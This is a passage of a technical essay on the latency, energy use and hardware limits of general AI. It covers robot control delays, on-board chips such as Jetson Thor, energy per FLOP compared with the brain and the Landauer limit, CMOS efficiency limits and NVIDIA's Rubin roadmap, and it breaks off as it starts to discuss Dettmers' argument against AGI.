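Real-time chunking makes movement smooth, but it does not make the robot much quicker to react. In the six-task experiment, the model started a new plan every half second. If something unexpected happened just after the robot captured an image, it could take about 0.6 seconds to respond, nearly three times as long as a person. Planning more often helps only up to a point, because each plan is still based on an old image. Over 4G and a slow connection, Jiang and colleagues calculate that overlapping the steps would raise the rate from 3.7 to 50.5 plans a second, but each plan would still arrive 273 ms late.

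### Listening and talking at once

A voice assistant that waits for its turn to speak has a similar budget. Suppose it runs Llama 3.1 70B on one H100 at the speeds calculated earlier from Erdil's assumptions, and its speech synthesiser needs ten tokens before it can start.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Making sure that the speaker has finished | 200 ms |
| Network, 5G and a good connection to the data centre | 40 ms |
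| Reading 1,000 tokens of conversation | 100 ms |
| Writing the first ten tokens | 250 ms |
| **Total before speech synthesis** | **590 ms** |

That is nearly 600 ms, the point at which a pause starts to suggest reluctance. With the slow connection, the total is 770 ms. The assistant could save most of the reading time by processing words as they arrive, but it cannot avoid the 200 ms of silence unless it predicts when the speaker will finish, as people do.

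Some speech models do not divide a conversation into turns. An early example is Moshi, a model with 7 billion weights that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. In every 80 ms slice of time, it takes in the user's sound and produces its own, which may be silence. It can therefore be interrupted, or say "mm-hm" while the user is still talking. Its delay is 160 ms at best and about 200 ms in practice, close to the usual gap between human speakers.

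Moshi also writes its words as text just before it says them, which greatly improved its answers in Kyutai's tests. It still answered only 23% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, while the text model it was built from answered 56%. Moshi therefore lost a lot of knowledge in exchange for speed, though better training might avoid some of that loss.

### What an on-board computer can run

| Computer | Peak arithmetic rate | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
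|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 2.1×10^15 FLOP/s (4-bit) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40 to 130 W |
| Jetson T3000 (due in early 2027) | 8.7×10^14 FLOP/s (4-bit) | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | about half as much |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 5.9×10^13 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 45 to 120 W |

The figure for Jetson Thor's arithmetic rate comes from NVIDIA. Xu and colleagues list half that rate, 1.0×10^15 FLOP/s, apparently because they leave out the speedup from skipping zeros. The T3000 has less than half Thor's arithmetic rate but the same bandwidth, and NVIDIA expects it to run language and robot models about as fast as Thor. Bandwidth therefore seems to matter more than arithmetic for these models, as it does on the DGX Spark.

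Dividing that bandwidth by the number of updates per second gives the largest model that Thor could run, if it fetched every weight once per update and did nothing else.

| Task | Updates per second | Most weights, at one byte each |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, as in Helix | 8 | 34 billion |
| Conversation, as in Moshi | 12.5 | 22 billion |
| Setting joint targets | 50 | 5.5 billion |
| Fast control, as in Helix | 200 | 1.4 billion |
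| Balance | 1,000 | 270 million |

Real models fall well short of these limits. Xu and colleagues found that models running on Thor with standard software took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds to respond. Even with action chunking, only 10 of the 19 setups produced movements fast enough for a robot that makes 20 movements a second.

The number of weights explained 9% of the variation on Thor. The number of sequential passes a model needed mattered more. VLA-0, which has 3.8 billion weights, writes its movements as text and needs 208 tokens for each plan. It took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size that refines a whole plan in a few steps.

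Better software and four-bit weights cut the response time of the robot models π0.5 from 318 to 44 ms and GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46 ms. A robot can therefore run a model of 3 to 4 billion weights on board more than 20 times a second. After these changes, GR00T spent 39% of its time preparing images and text on the CPU, and a faster GPU would not shorten that step.

### One intelligence or two?

A general AI may consist of several parts if they work together closely enough. While Helix was being trained, errors in the robot's movements changed the weights of both its slow model and its fast one. But when the robot is operating, the slow model sends its plan to the fast model and receives nothing back directly, so it gets information about the result only through the robot's sensors.

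Helix's slow and fast models can be considered one intelligence if information from the slow model reaches the fast one in time to be useful. A difference in speed alone doesn't make them two, since a person has one mind even though the spinal cord starts to correct a pushed arm before the brain can respond. Helix's slow model updates every 111 to 143 ms, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels 11 to 14 centimetres. If something falls off a table, the robot should catch a sponge but not a knife. Unless the slow model has already recognised the object, the fast model has to tell them apart with only 80 million weights.

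Sending more information between the parts takes longer. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's language model on a server and the part that produces its movements on the robot. For every plan, the server would have to send the robot the stored keys and values, which takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. In most cases, running everything on the robot would be faster. Helix's single list of numbers is much quicker to send but carries less detail.

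The fast part can also correct an old plan. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) trains a small model on the robot to combine delayed output from a remote model with current camera input.

The parts can also be much more independent. In *VLA-ULAP* (2026), a separately trained local model with 7.4 million weights fills in movements between calls to a large remote model. The local model takes 21 ms on a small on-board computer and roughly halves the number of calls. In simulations that included the delays, the combination beat π0.5 alone by 11 and 15.5 percentage points on two tasks. Some tasks evidently don't need close coordination, though a simulation of two tasks is weak evidence of how well the combination would handle surprises that require broad knowledge.

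For now, robots that use the largest models have to divide the work between onboard computers and a server. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB, about four times Jetson Thor's memory, so a robot that relied on it for planning would need a connection to a server. If that connection failed, the robot would have to rely on the smaller models it carried.

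## Energy, from the physical minimum to the data centre

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, draws up to 130 watts and is too small to run the largest models. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Both use far more energy than the physical minimum.

### The physical minimum

Erasing information always releases some heat. The least energy that erasing one bit can take, called the Landauer limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is:

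energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing a bit that could have been 0 or 1 leaves it with one known value, which halves the number of possible states of the computer. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the erasure must release heat into the surroundings, increasing their disorder to compensate.

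At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules. A budget of 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, therefore allows at most about 7×10^21 erasures a second.

Carlsmith uses this number to look for an upper bound on the computing needed to match the brain. An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. With eight-bit numbers, a perfect computer running on 20 watts could perform at most 9×10^20 FLOP/s. The most efficient digital multiplier designs erase about 512 bits per eight-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

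The brain does not work in FLOP, however, so the bound needs two more assumptions:

1. Each basic useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or releases at least as much heat as erasing one would.
2. One FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about such an operation.

Assumption 1 could be false in principle. A machine that adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum can recover the other, so it has erased nothing. Engineers call this reversible computing, and in theory it works for any computation. But it would need extremely delicate hardware, and the brain seems to work very differently. A single spike releases at least about 10^10 times as much energy as the Landauer limit. Even one molecule of ATP, which fuels cells, releases about 36 times the limit.

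The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the brain almost certainly needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second, so on that view 2×10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. Carlsmith points out that this argument depends on how much energy cells use and barely on the Landauer limit. Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible, which is part of the reason for doubting that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

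By rough estimates, about 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins, rather than to computing. Subtracting that would lower the bound by less than half.

### From the limit to a working chip

Carlsmith calculates that the V100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, uses about a billion times the Landauer limit for each FLOP. Two of Carlsmith's other figures roughly account for this: an eight-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors, and current digital computers use 100,000 to a million times the limit to erase each bit.

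Engineers measure such energies in picojoules (pJ). One picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, or about 300 million times the Landauer limit. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), the logic for one multiplication and one addition takes 0.1 to 5 pJ. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports that a FLOP takes about 18 times as much energy in a GPU's general-purpose units as in the units built for matrix arithmetic.

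Fetching numbers from memory usually takes more energy than doing arithmetic on them, and published figures for the fetch energy differ. For HBM3E, the memory in many current accelerators, *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 pJ per bit and *LLMET* (2026) gives 5.74. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models the next generation, HBM4, at 6.24 to 6.73. Estimates for LPDDR5, the low-power memory in phones and robots, range from 6.6 in *LLMET* to 20 in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025). The table converts these figures to energy per byte.

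| Step | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 0.000000003 pJ | Landauer limit |
| One multiplication and one addition, logic only | 0.1 to 5 pJ | *Predictive first-principles simulations* |
| Passing one byte to a chip in the same package, interface only | 2 pJ | *RPU* |
| Reading one byte from on-chip memory | 4 to 7 pJ | *LLMET* |
| Reading one byte from HBM | 28 to 54 pJ | *RPU*; *LLMET*; *Understanding the Power Consumption* |
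| Reading one byte from LPDDR5 | 53 to 160 pJ | *LLMET*; *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
| Cooling and power conversion | adds 10 to 50% | *Predictive first-principles simulations* |

Signals to a chip in another package or another rack travel further and take more energy than the table's 2 pJ.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common claim that fetching a byte from off-chip memory takes about 100 times as much energy as fetching one from on-chip memory. For HBM, the table gives a ratio of 4 to 14. The ratio of 100 fits older designs with small caches and memory on separate modules. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites measurements of such chips, in which fetching 64 bits took 10 to 100 pJ from a cache and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ from off-chip memory.

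Even at the lower ratio, data movement uses most of the energy when a model writes for one user. For each token, Llama 3.1 70B at one byte per weight needs 2 to 4 joules to fetch its weights from HBM and at most 0.35 joules for the arithmetic. Sharing the fetch among 100 users cuts each user's part of it to 0.02 to 0.04 joules, and saves money for the same reason.

### The power needed for 10^15 FLOP/s

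An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with two-byte numbers, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. It draws up to 700 watts (*Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models*, 2025), 35 times as much as the brain.

Real workloads are less efficient. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy that GPUs used to run 46 models. On a B200, which is newer than the H100, the 32-billion-weight model Qwen 3 32B took 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 joules when it reasoned through problems. At 64 billion FLOP per token, that is 2.4 and 4.9 pJ per FLOP. (The true figures are a little lower, because this count leaves out attention and the reading of prompts.)

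| Case | Energy per FLOP | Power for 10^15 FLOP/s | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, advertised peak, four-bit numbers | 0.06 pJ | 62 W | 3 times |
| H100, peak, two-byte numbers | 0.7 pJ | 700 W | 35 times |
| B200, measured, conversation | 2.4 pJ | 2,400 W | 120 times |
| B200, measured, reasoning | 4.9 pJ | 4,900 W | 240 times |
| H100 writing for one user with Llama 3.1 70B | up to 140 pJ | up to 140,000 W | up to 7,000 times |

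The last row assumes that the chip generates 35 tokens a second, as calculated earlier, and draws its full rated power. The chip keeps drawing power while its arithmetic units wait for the weights.

The comparison with the brain depends on the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At an H100's peak efficiency, the low end would require 7 watts, less than the brain uses, and the high end 70 kilowatts. *Data Gravity* assumes 10^18 operations a second, which would make the brain a thousand times as efficient as Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 does.

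### Energy per task

Measuring energy per task avoids this problem because it doesn't require guessing how many operations the brain performs. It can also reverse the result. A person who spends five minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head uses about 6,000 joules of brain energy, while a chip uses a tiny fraction of a joule for the same multiplication.

On harder tasks, models and brains are closer in energy use. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured 86 models on seven tests, including recent questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours (Wh) of GPU energy per correct answer. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules. A contestant has three hours for 15 questions, so their brain uses 4 Wh per question, whether or not the answer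 is right. The most efficient models therefore solve these problems with less energy than a brain, although their chips probably use over a hundred times as much energy per operation.

This comparison somewhat favours the models because it leaves out the energy used to train them and to run the rest of the data centre, while the brain's 20 watts include the energy it uses to learn and to keep the body alive. On the other hand, the comparison also leaves out the rest of the contestant's body, which needs several times as much energy as the brain.

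Two models can also use very different amounts of energy on the same hardware. On one graphics card, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used a geometric mean of 1,307 Wh per test across Yang and Armour's seven tests and scored 77.6. Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning used an average of 49 Wh per test and scored 79.5. The number of operations does not reliably predict energy use either. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 70 times as many weights as the smallest one used only 7.3 times as much energy per token.

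### Measured energy per prompt

The most complete published measurement comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. The accelerators used 0.14 Wh, their supporting processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle spare machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion the remaining 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, the user's own device and the internet connection.

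The whole service therefore used about 1.7 times as much energy as the active accelerators. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only accelerators, in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in what is counted and how the hardware is run. For example, two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B gave about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt, and one ran a single request at a time.

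| Measurement | Energy | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Accelerators, supporting computers, spare machines, cooling and power conversion |
| The same, counted narrowly | 0.10 Wh | Accelerators in the most efficient data centres |
| Average ChatGPT prompt, 2025 (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman) | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Average conversational answer, 2026 (Chung and colleagues) | 0.05 Wh | Busy GPUs only |
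| Average answer to a reasoning problem, 2026 (Chung and colleagues) | 1.3 Wh | Busy GPUs only |

Google's median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, including very long ones, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. A prompt that sets an AI agent working for an hour would be in that share.

The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines.

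Processing pictures and video takes more energy than processing text. In Chung and colleagues' tests, adding images to the input multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. This was partly because the CPUs could not prepare the pictures fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. Such increases would add substantially to the energy use of a general AI that watches its surroundings all day.

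### What reasoning adds

Chung and colleagues found that reasoning problems took 25 times as much energy per answer as conversation. The answers were ten times as long. Each token also took more energy, because long answers fill the memory with stored keys and values, so fewer users can share each fetch of the weights.

Yang and Armour found a much smaller increase of 3.7 times on average. They gave the same model the same questions with reasoning switched on and off, whereas Chung and colleagues compared hard problems with casual chat. The 3.7 is therefore the better estimate of what reasoning itself adds, while the 25 also includes the effect of harder questions. Yang and Armour's figure may be low for the longest problems, because they cut answers off at a fixed length.

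The extra energy does not always produce better answers. Reasoning raised the median score by 4.5 points, but 8 of the 44 pairs did worse with it, partly because of the cut-off. When Yang and Armour allowed four models longer answers, AIME scores rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. In the final doubling of the limit, one model used an extra 1 Wh for each point gained, while another used an extra 239 Wh per point. Tokens near the end of a long answer took two to five times as much energy as those at the start.

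*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports the same trade-off with much shorter reasoning. For every model and test, a limit of 1,024 tokens gave the most correct answers but never the most per joule. At the other extreme, *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning* estimates that a long prompt to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 uses over 33 Wh, about a hundred times its estimate for an ordinary query.

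### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that an AI much more intelligent than people would need more power than any country can generate. They calculate it like this:

1. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in detail, used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, which would take 2.7 gigawatts.
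2. Stiefel and Coggan put the brain's own power at 12 watts and conclude that it is 9×10^8 times as efficient as the computer.
3. The simulation needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity, so they multiply by another 30,000. This gives 2.7×10^13.
4. They assume that a superintelligence must surpass a person threefold, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

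Multiplying 12 watts by 2.7×10^13 and by 3 gives 9.7×10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. If the AI has to outdo all eight billion people together, it needs eight billion times as much power.

Step 2 contains an error, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25×10^8. Correcting it lowers the result by a factor of four, but the result is still about 200 times the capacity of the United States.

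The main assumption is that a machine must do as much computing as a detailed brain simulation. Blue Brain's computer ran at about 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s for those eight hours. At that rate, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4×10^23 FLOP/s, or 400 million times Carlsmith's estimate. The computer's poor efficiency, about 185 pJ per FLOP, increases energy use by only a factor of 40 to 80 compared with the B200 measurements.

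Stiefel and Coggan accept that an AI need not copy the brain's structure and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but they insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They do not count success in limited areas, such as writing text, as evidence against their view. But the principle fails for a pocket calculator, which a computer can match without simulating its transistors. AI has also moved well beyond what they considered in 2023, and models now finish day-long software projects on chips that draw kilowatts.

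Those models still lack some human abilities, which might need far more computing. Even so, 10^21 FLOP/s would take 2.4 to 4.9 gigawatts at the B200's measured efficiency, which is the output of a few large power stations. Stiefel and Coggan's method gives roughly 100,000 times more than that for a single brain. Their conclusion holds only if intelligence depends on simulating much of the chemistry inside cells, and they give no evidence that it does.

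### One machine, billions of machines, or one in a robot

Powering one general AI looks easy. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would draw 4 to 8 kilowatts, based on the B200 measurements and Google's factor of 1.7 for everything around the accelerators. That is about as much as a large electric cooker with everything on. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost between 80 cents and $1.70 an hour. If the AI needed 10^17 FLOP/s, it would cost $80 to $170 an hour, still within the range of professional fees. The chips cost more than their power. For the same throughput on four kinds of hardware, Yang and Armour estimate $24,000 to $34,000 for the accelerators and $500 to $1,700 a year for their electricity.

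The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. All of that power would run about 6 to 12 million general AIs at 4 to 8 kilowatts each. Running one for each of eight billion people would take ten to twenty times as much electricity as the world now generates, before any savings from better chips or from circuits that tolerate occasional errors.

But people may not need an AI that thinks for them all day. If eight billion people each sent 50 prompts a day, at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh each, they would use 35 terawatt-hours a year, about 8% of what data centres used in 2024. If every prompt were instead a reasoning problem like those in Chung and colleagues' paper, the total would be about 320 terawatt-hours a year.

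Mobile robots have the tightest energy budget. A humanoid robot carries a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours, which accelerators drawing 2.4 to 4.9 kilowatts would drain in 25 to 50 minutes, even if the robot never moved. A robot's computer also serves only one user, so it cannot spread the energy for fetching weights over many requests. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* calculates that reading a model with 7 billion two-byte weights from LPDDR5 takes 2.24 joules per token. At ten tokens a second, memory alone would use 22 watts, or about 7 watts by *LLMET*'s lower figure.

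Controlling the body takes much less energy. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a chip that would run a robot-control model 50 times a second on 3.9 watts, about half of which would go to reading memory. The chip would save energy by storing the weights in very few bits, but it hasn't been built. Jetson Thor already exists, and at its full 130 watts it would drain the same battery in about 15 hours, so the motors are likely to drain it first.

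## How far conventional AI chips can still improve

Even the newest accelerators use more than ten million times as much energy per FLOP as the Landauer limit, so physics allows large improvements in efficiency. Conventional chips will be able to achieve only part of this improvement, and several of the methods that made them faster are nearing their limits.

NVIDIA's Rubin, sold in racks of 72, is the newest accelerator in large-scale production. The table compares it with the H100, which came out four years earlier. The table's arithmetic rates exclude the speedup from skipping zeros, which NVIDIA includes when it advertises 5×10^16 FLOP/s for Rubin.

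| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.0×10^15 FLOP/s | 4.0×10^15 FLOP/s | 4 times | 41% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.0×10^15 FLOP/s | 1.75×10^16 FLOP/s | 9 times | 72% |
| Fastest format | 2.0×10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s (4-bit) | 18 times | 105% |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.8 times | 55% |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 times | 38% |
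| Power | 0.7 kW | about 1.8 kW | 2.6 times | 27% |
| 16-bit FLOP per joule | 1.4×10^12 | 2.2×10^12 | 1.6 times | 12% |

The power figure for Rubin comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, which puts it 0.4 kW above the previous generation.

From the H100 to the Rubin, memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed if each chip uses its fastest number format, but faster at a fixed 16 bits. In the fastest formats, the Rubin's four-bit weights take up half as many bytes as the H100's eight-bit ones, which makes up for some of the gap. An H100 then needs a batch of about 300 requests before arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights, and a Rubin needs about 460.

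Memory capacity grew more slowly than either, and did not grow at all between the GB300 and Rubin. That combination gives users faster answers, because a Rubin can read its full memory in 15 ms, which allows 67 tokens a second, compared with 28 for a GB300.

The finished product is slower than NVIDIA first announced. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that in January 2026 the company promised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s for the links between chips in a rack, double the previous link bandwidth. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3 TB/s for the links.

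### Smaller transistors and lower voltage

A chip computes with transistors, which are electrical switches, and uses most of its energy to charge and discharge them and the wires between them. The energy used to charge and discharge a wire is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors save energy partly because they sit closer together and need shorter wires.

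The wires in chips have hardly improved. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the charge a wire stores per centimetre, at a given voltage, stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. They also cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037, which would shorten the wires by about a fifth. Transistors could in theory become much smaller, but a gate cannot be narrower than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, about half a nanometre.

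Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. At 0.5 volts, the wires would use half as much energy, and at 0.2 volts they would use a twelfth. But a transistor at low voltage does not switch off properly. At room temperature, its current falls at best tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum, a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off. A chip with billions of such transistors would make constant errors. Estimates of the practical minimum range from 0.2 to 0.5 volts.

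### Fewer bits and more silicon

Lower precision has contributed more than either in recent years. The number of transistors in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, from about 300 for four-bit numbers to about 4,800 for 16-bit ones. Rubin does nearly nine times as many four-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. From the H100 to Rubin, operations per joule rose 6.8-fold in each chip's fastest format but only 1.6-fold at 16 bits.

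Chip makers cannot repeat this many times, because four-bit numbers can lose at most three more bits.

Chipmakers can also use more silicon. The machines that print chips can expose only about 800 square millimetres at once, and the H100 fills that area. Rubin joins two pieces of silicon this size, called dies, in one package. It has 336 billion transistors, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*, compared with 80 billion in the H100. A second die doubles the package's arithmetic speed but also nearly doubles its power use, so the package is not much more efficient.

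### Faster memory

Each Rubin package has eight stacks of HBM, and power limits how fast the chip can read them. Reading 19.2 TB per second takes 0.5 to 1 kW of the package's 1.8 kW, at the published energies of 3.4 to 6.7 pJ per bit. Doubling the bandwidth without more efficient memory would take another 0.5 to 1 kW. That is at least 40% of the power now left for the rest of the package, and at the higher energy per bit it is more than all of it.

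Memory supply is another limit. In the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, Park (2026) calculates that 1,000 Rubin racks a month need 576,000 stacks of HBM4 memory.

NVIDIA also sells the Groq 3, a chip that keeps weights in on-chip memory, in separate racks that work alongside Rubin. Hashrate Index lists its bandwidth at about 80 TB/s, four times Rubin's. But each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so storing the weights of Kimi K2.6 would take a thousand of them. *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%* (Zheng, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also announced a partnership with Cerebras on December 1, 2026. In the combined system, GB300s process the prompt and Cerebras wafers generate the answer. NVIDIA evidently does not expect HBM alone to satisfy customers who want the fastest output.

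### Denser racks

A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM and a peak speed of 2.5×10^18 FLOP/s at four-bit precision. Its GPUs alone draw about 130 kW. Zheng reports that 500 racks make up 100 MW of capacity, or 200 kW per rack.

Racks of AI chips are dense because copper wires carry very fast signals only a short distance. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that a 72-GPU rack contains 5,000 copper cables with a total length of two miles. Packing more chips within reach of each other requires removing more heat from the same space and finding room for the wires.

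Software can make better use of the power supply. Data centres usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at the same time, which rarely happens. In *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Andy730 reports NVIDIA's Ian Buck as saying that software that caps the racks' total power use lets operators install up to 40% more of them on the same supply.

### The limit for standard transistors

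Almost all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become. They add up two kinds of energy for each four-bit operation:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (charge stored per metre per volt × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range instead of a single value:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
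|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3×10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Charge per metre of wire per volt, compared with today | one tenth | the same |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

In the best case, switching a transistor takes about ten times the energy of the Landauer limit, because a transistor operating at the limit would be too unreliable. The range for the number of switches is wide because a chip needs more than multipliers. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need, and that the extra ones mostly control and coordinate the work. They leave out leakage current through transistors that are off because it is tiny in modern designs.

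A computer then drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result (the geometric mean) was 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

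The same comparison for Rubin leaves a factor of about 130 at 16 bits and 240 at four bits. The four-bit factor is larger because Rubin gains less from low precision than the square rule predicts.

Ho and colleagues cite evidence that computing per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since, or grown about 29% a year. At the slower pace, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take 21 years, until about 2044, with a one-standard-deviation range from the late 2030s to about 2050. At 16 bits, however, progress since the H100 has been less than half as fast.

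At the estimated limit, 10^15 FLOP/s would take 0.2 watts at four bits and 3.4 watts at 16 bits, both less than the brain's 20 watts. But the estimate leaves out wires outside the arithmetic units. Fetching one bit from ordinary memory now takes about 5 pJ, enough for more than 20,000 four-bit operations at the limit. Unless memory improves too, a model that writes for a single user would gain almost nothing from arithmetic this efficient.

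The limit would eventually affect prices as well. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000. If chips stopped becoming more efficient and electricity prices stayed constant, even free chips would make computing only 11 times cheaper.

### Stacked chips and optical links

Shorter wires save energy with any kind of transistor, so the next conventional step is to stack chips. HBM sits beside the processor, and memory stacked directly on top would be much closer to the arithmetic units. Reading HBM takes 4 to 14 times as much energy as reading on-chip memory, which gives a rough idea of the energy that shorter paths could save.

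Heat is the main obstacle to stacking processor layers. Rubin already gives off about 1.8 kW from roughly 1,600 square millimetres of processor, more than ten times as much per unit of area as an electric hob. Heat from a lower layer would have to pass through the layer above it. A fault in any layer can also ruin the whole stack.

Optical links could connect chips that are further apart. The energy needed to send a signal through a wire rises with distance, while light in a fibre loses very little over the length of a data centre. Most of the energy in an optical link goes into converting electrical signals to light and back, so engineers are moving the converters into the same package as the switch chip. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch, which connects Rubin racks to each other, has built-in optics of this kind and carries 102.4 terabits per second, according to Hashrate Index.

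The links inside the rack are still copper. Each Rubin chip can exchange 3 TB per second with the other chips in its rack but only 0.45 TB per second with the rest of the data centre. Faster optical links would let a model spread over several racks with less slowdown. They would not shorten the delay for each message much, because an all-reduce takes several microseconds to start, while light crosses ten metres of fibre in only 0.05 microseconds.

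| Planned for | Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin, with two dies per package and 72 packages per rack | Over 1,000 racks a month |
| 2027 | Rubin Ultra, with four dies and 1 TB of HBM | NVIDIA reportedly tested versions with much less memory |
| 2027 | Kyber, a rack for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs | Reportedly delayed to 2028, which NVIDIA denies |

The news site Wccftech reported the plan for Rubin Ultra. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware said that a memory shortage had led NVIDIA to test Rubin Ultra designs with as little as 192 GB, less than Rubin has now (*Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*).

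NVIDIA's Kyber rack was supposed to deliver four times the performance of a Blackwell rack, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on problems with the large circuit board that connects the rack's parts. NVIDIA denied the delay, but Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, treats the episode as a sign that such hardware remains hard to scale up. A week later, NVIDIA said that its roadmap was intact, though Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not address the reported delay.

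### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers is known for methods that store models in fewer bits, and argues from the hardware:

1. Moving data takes more time and energy the further it has to go. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper but help much less with data movement. A company could easily build a chip with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, but its memory could not keep it busy.
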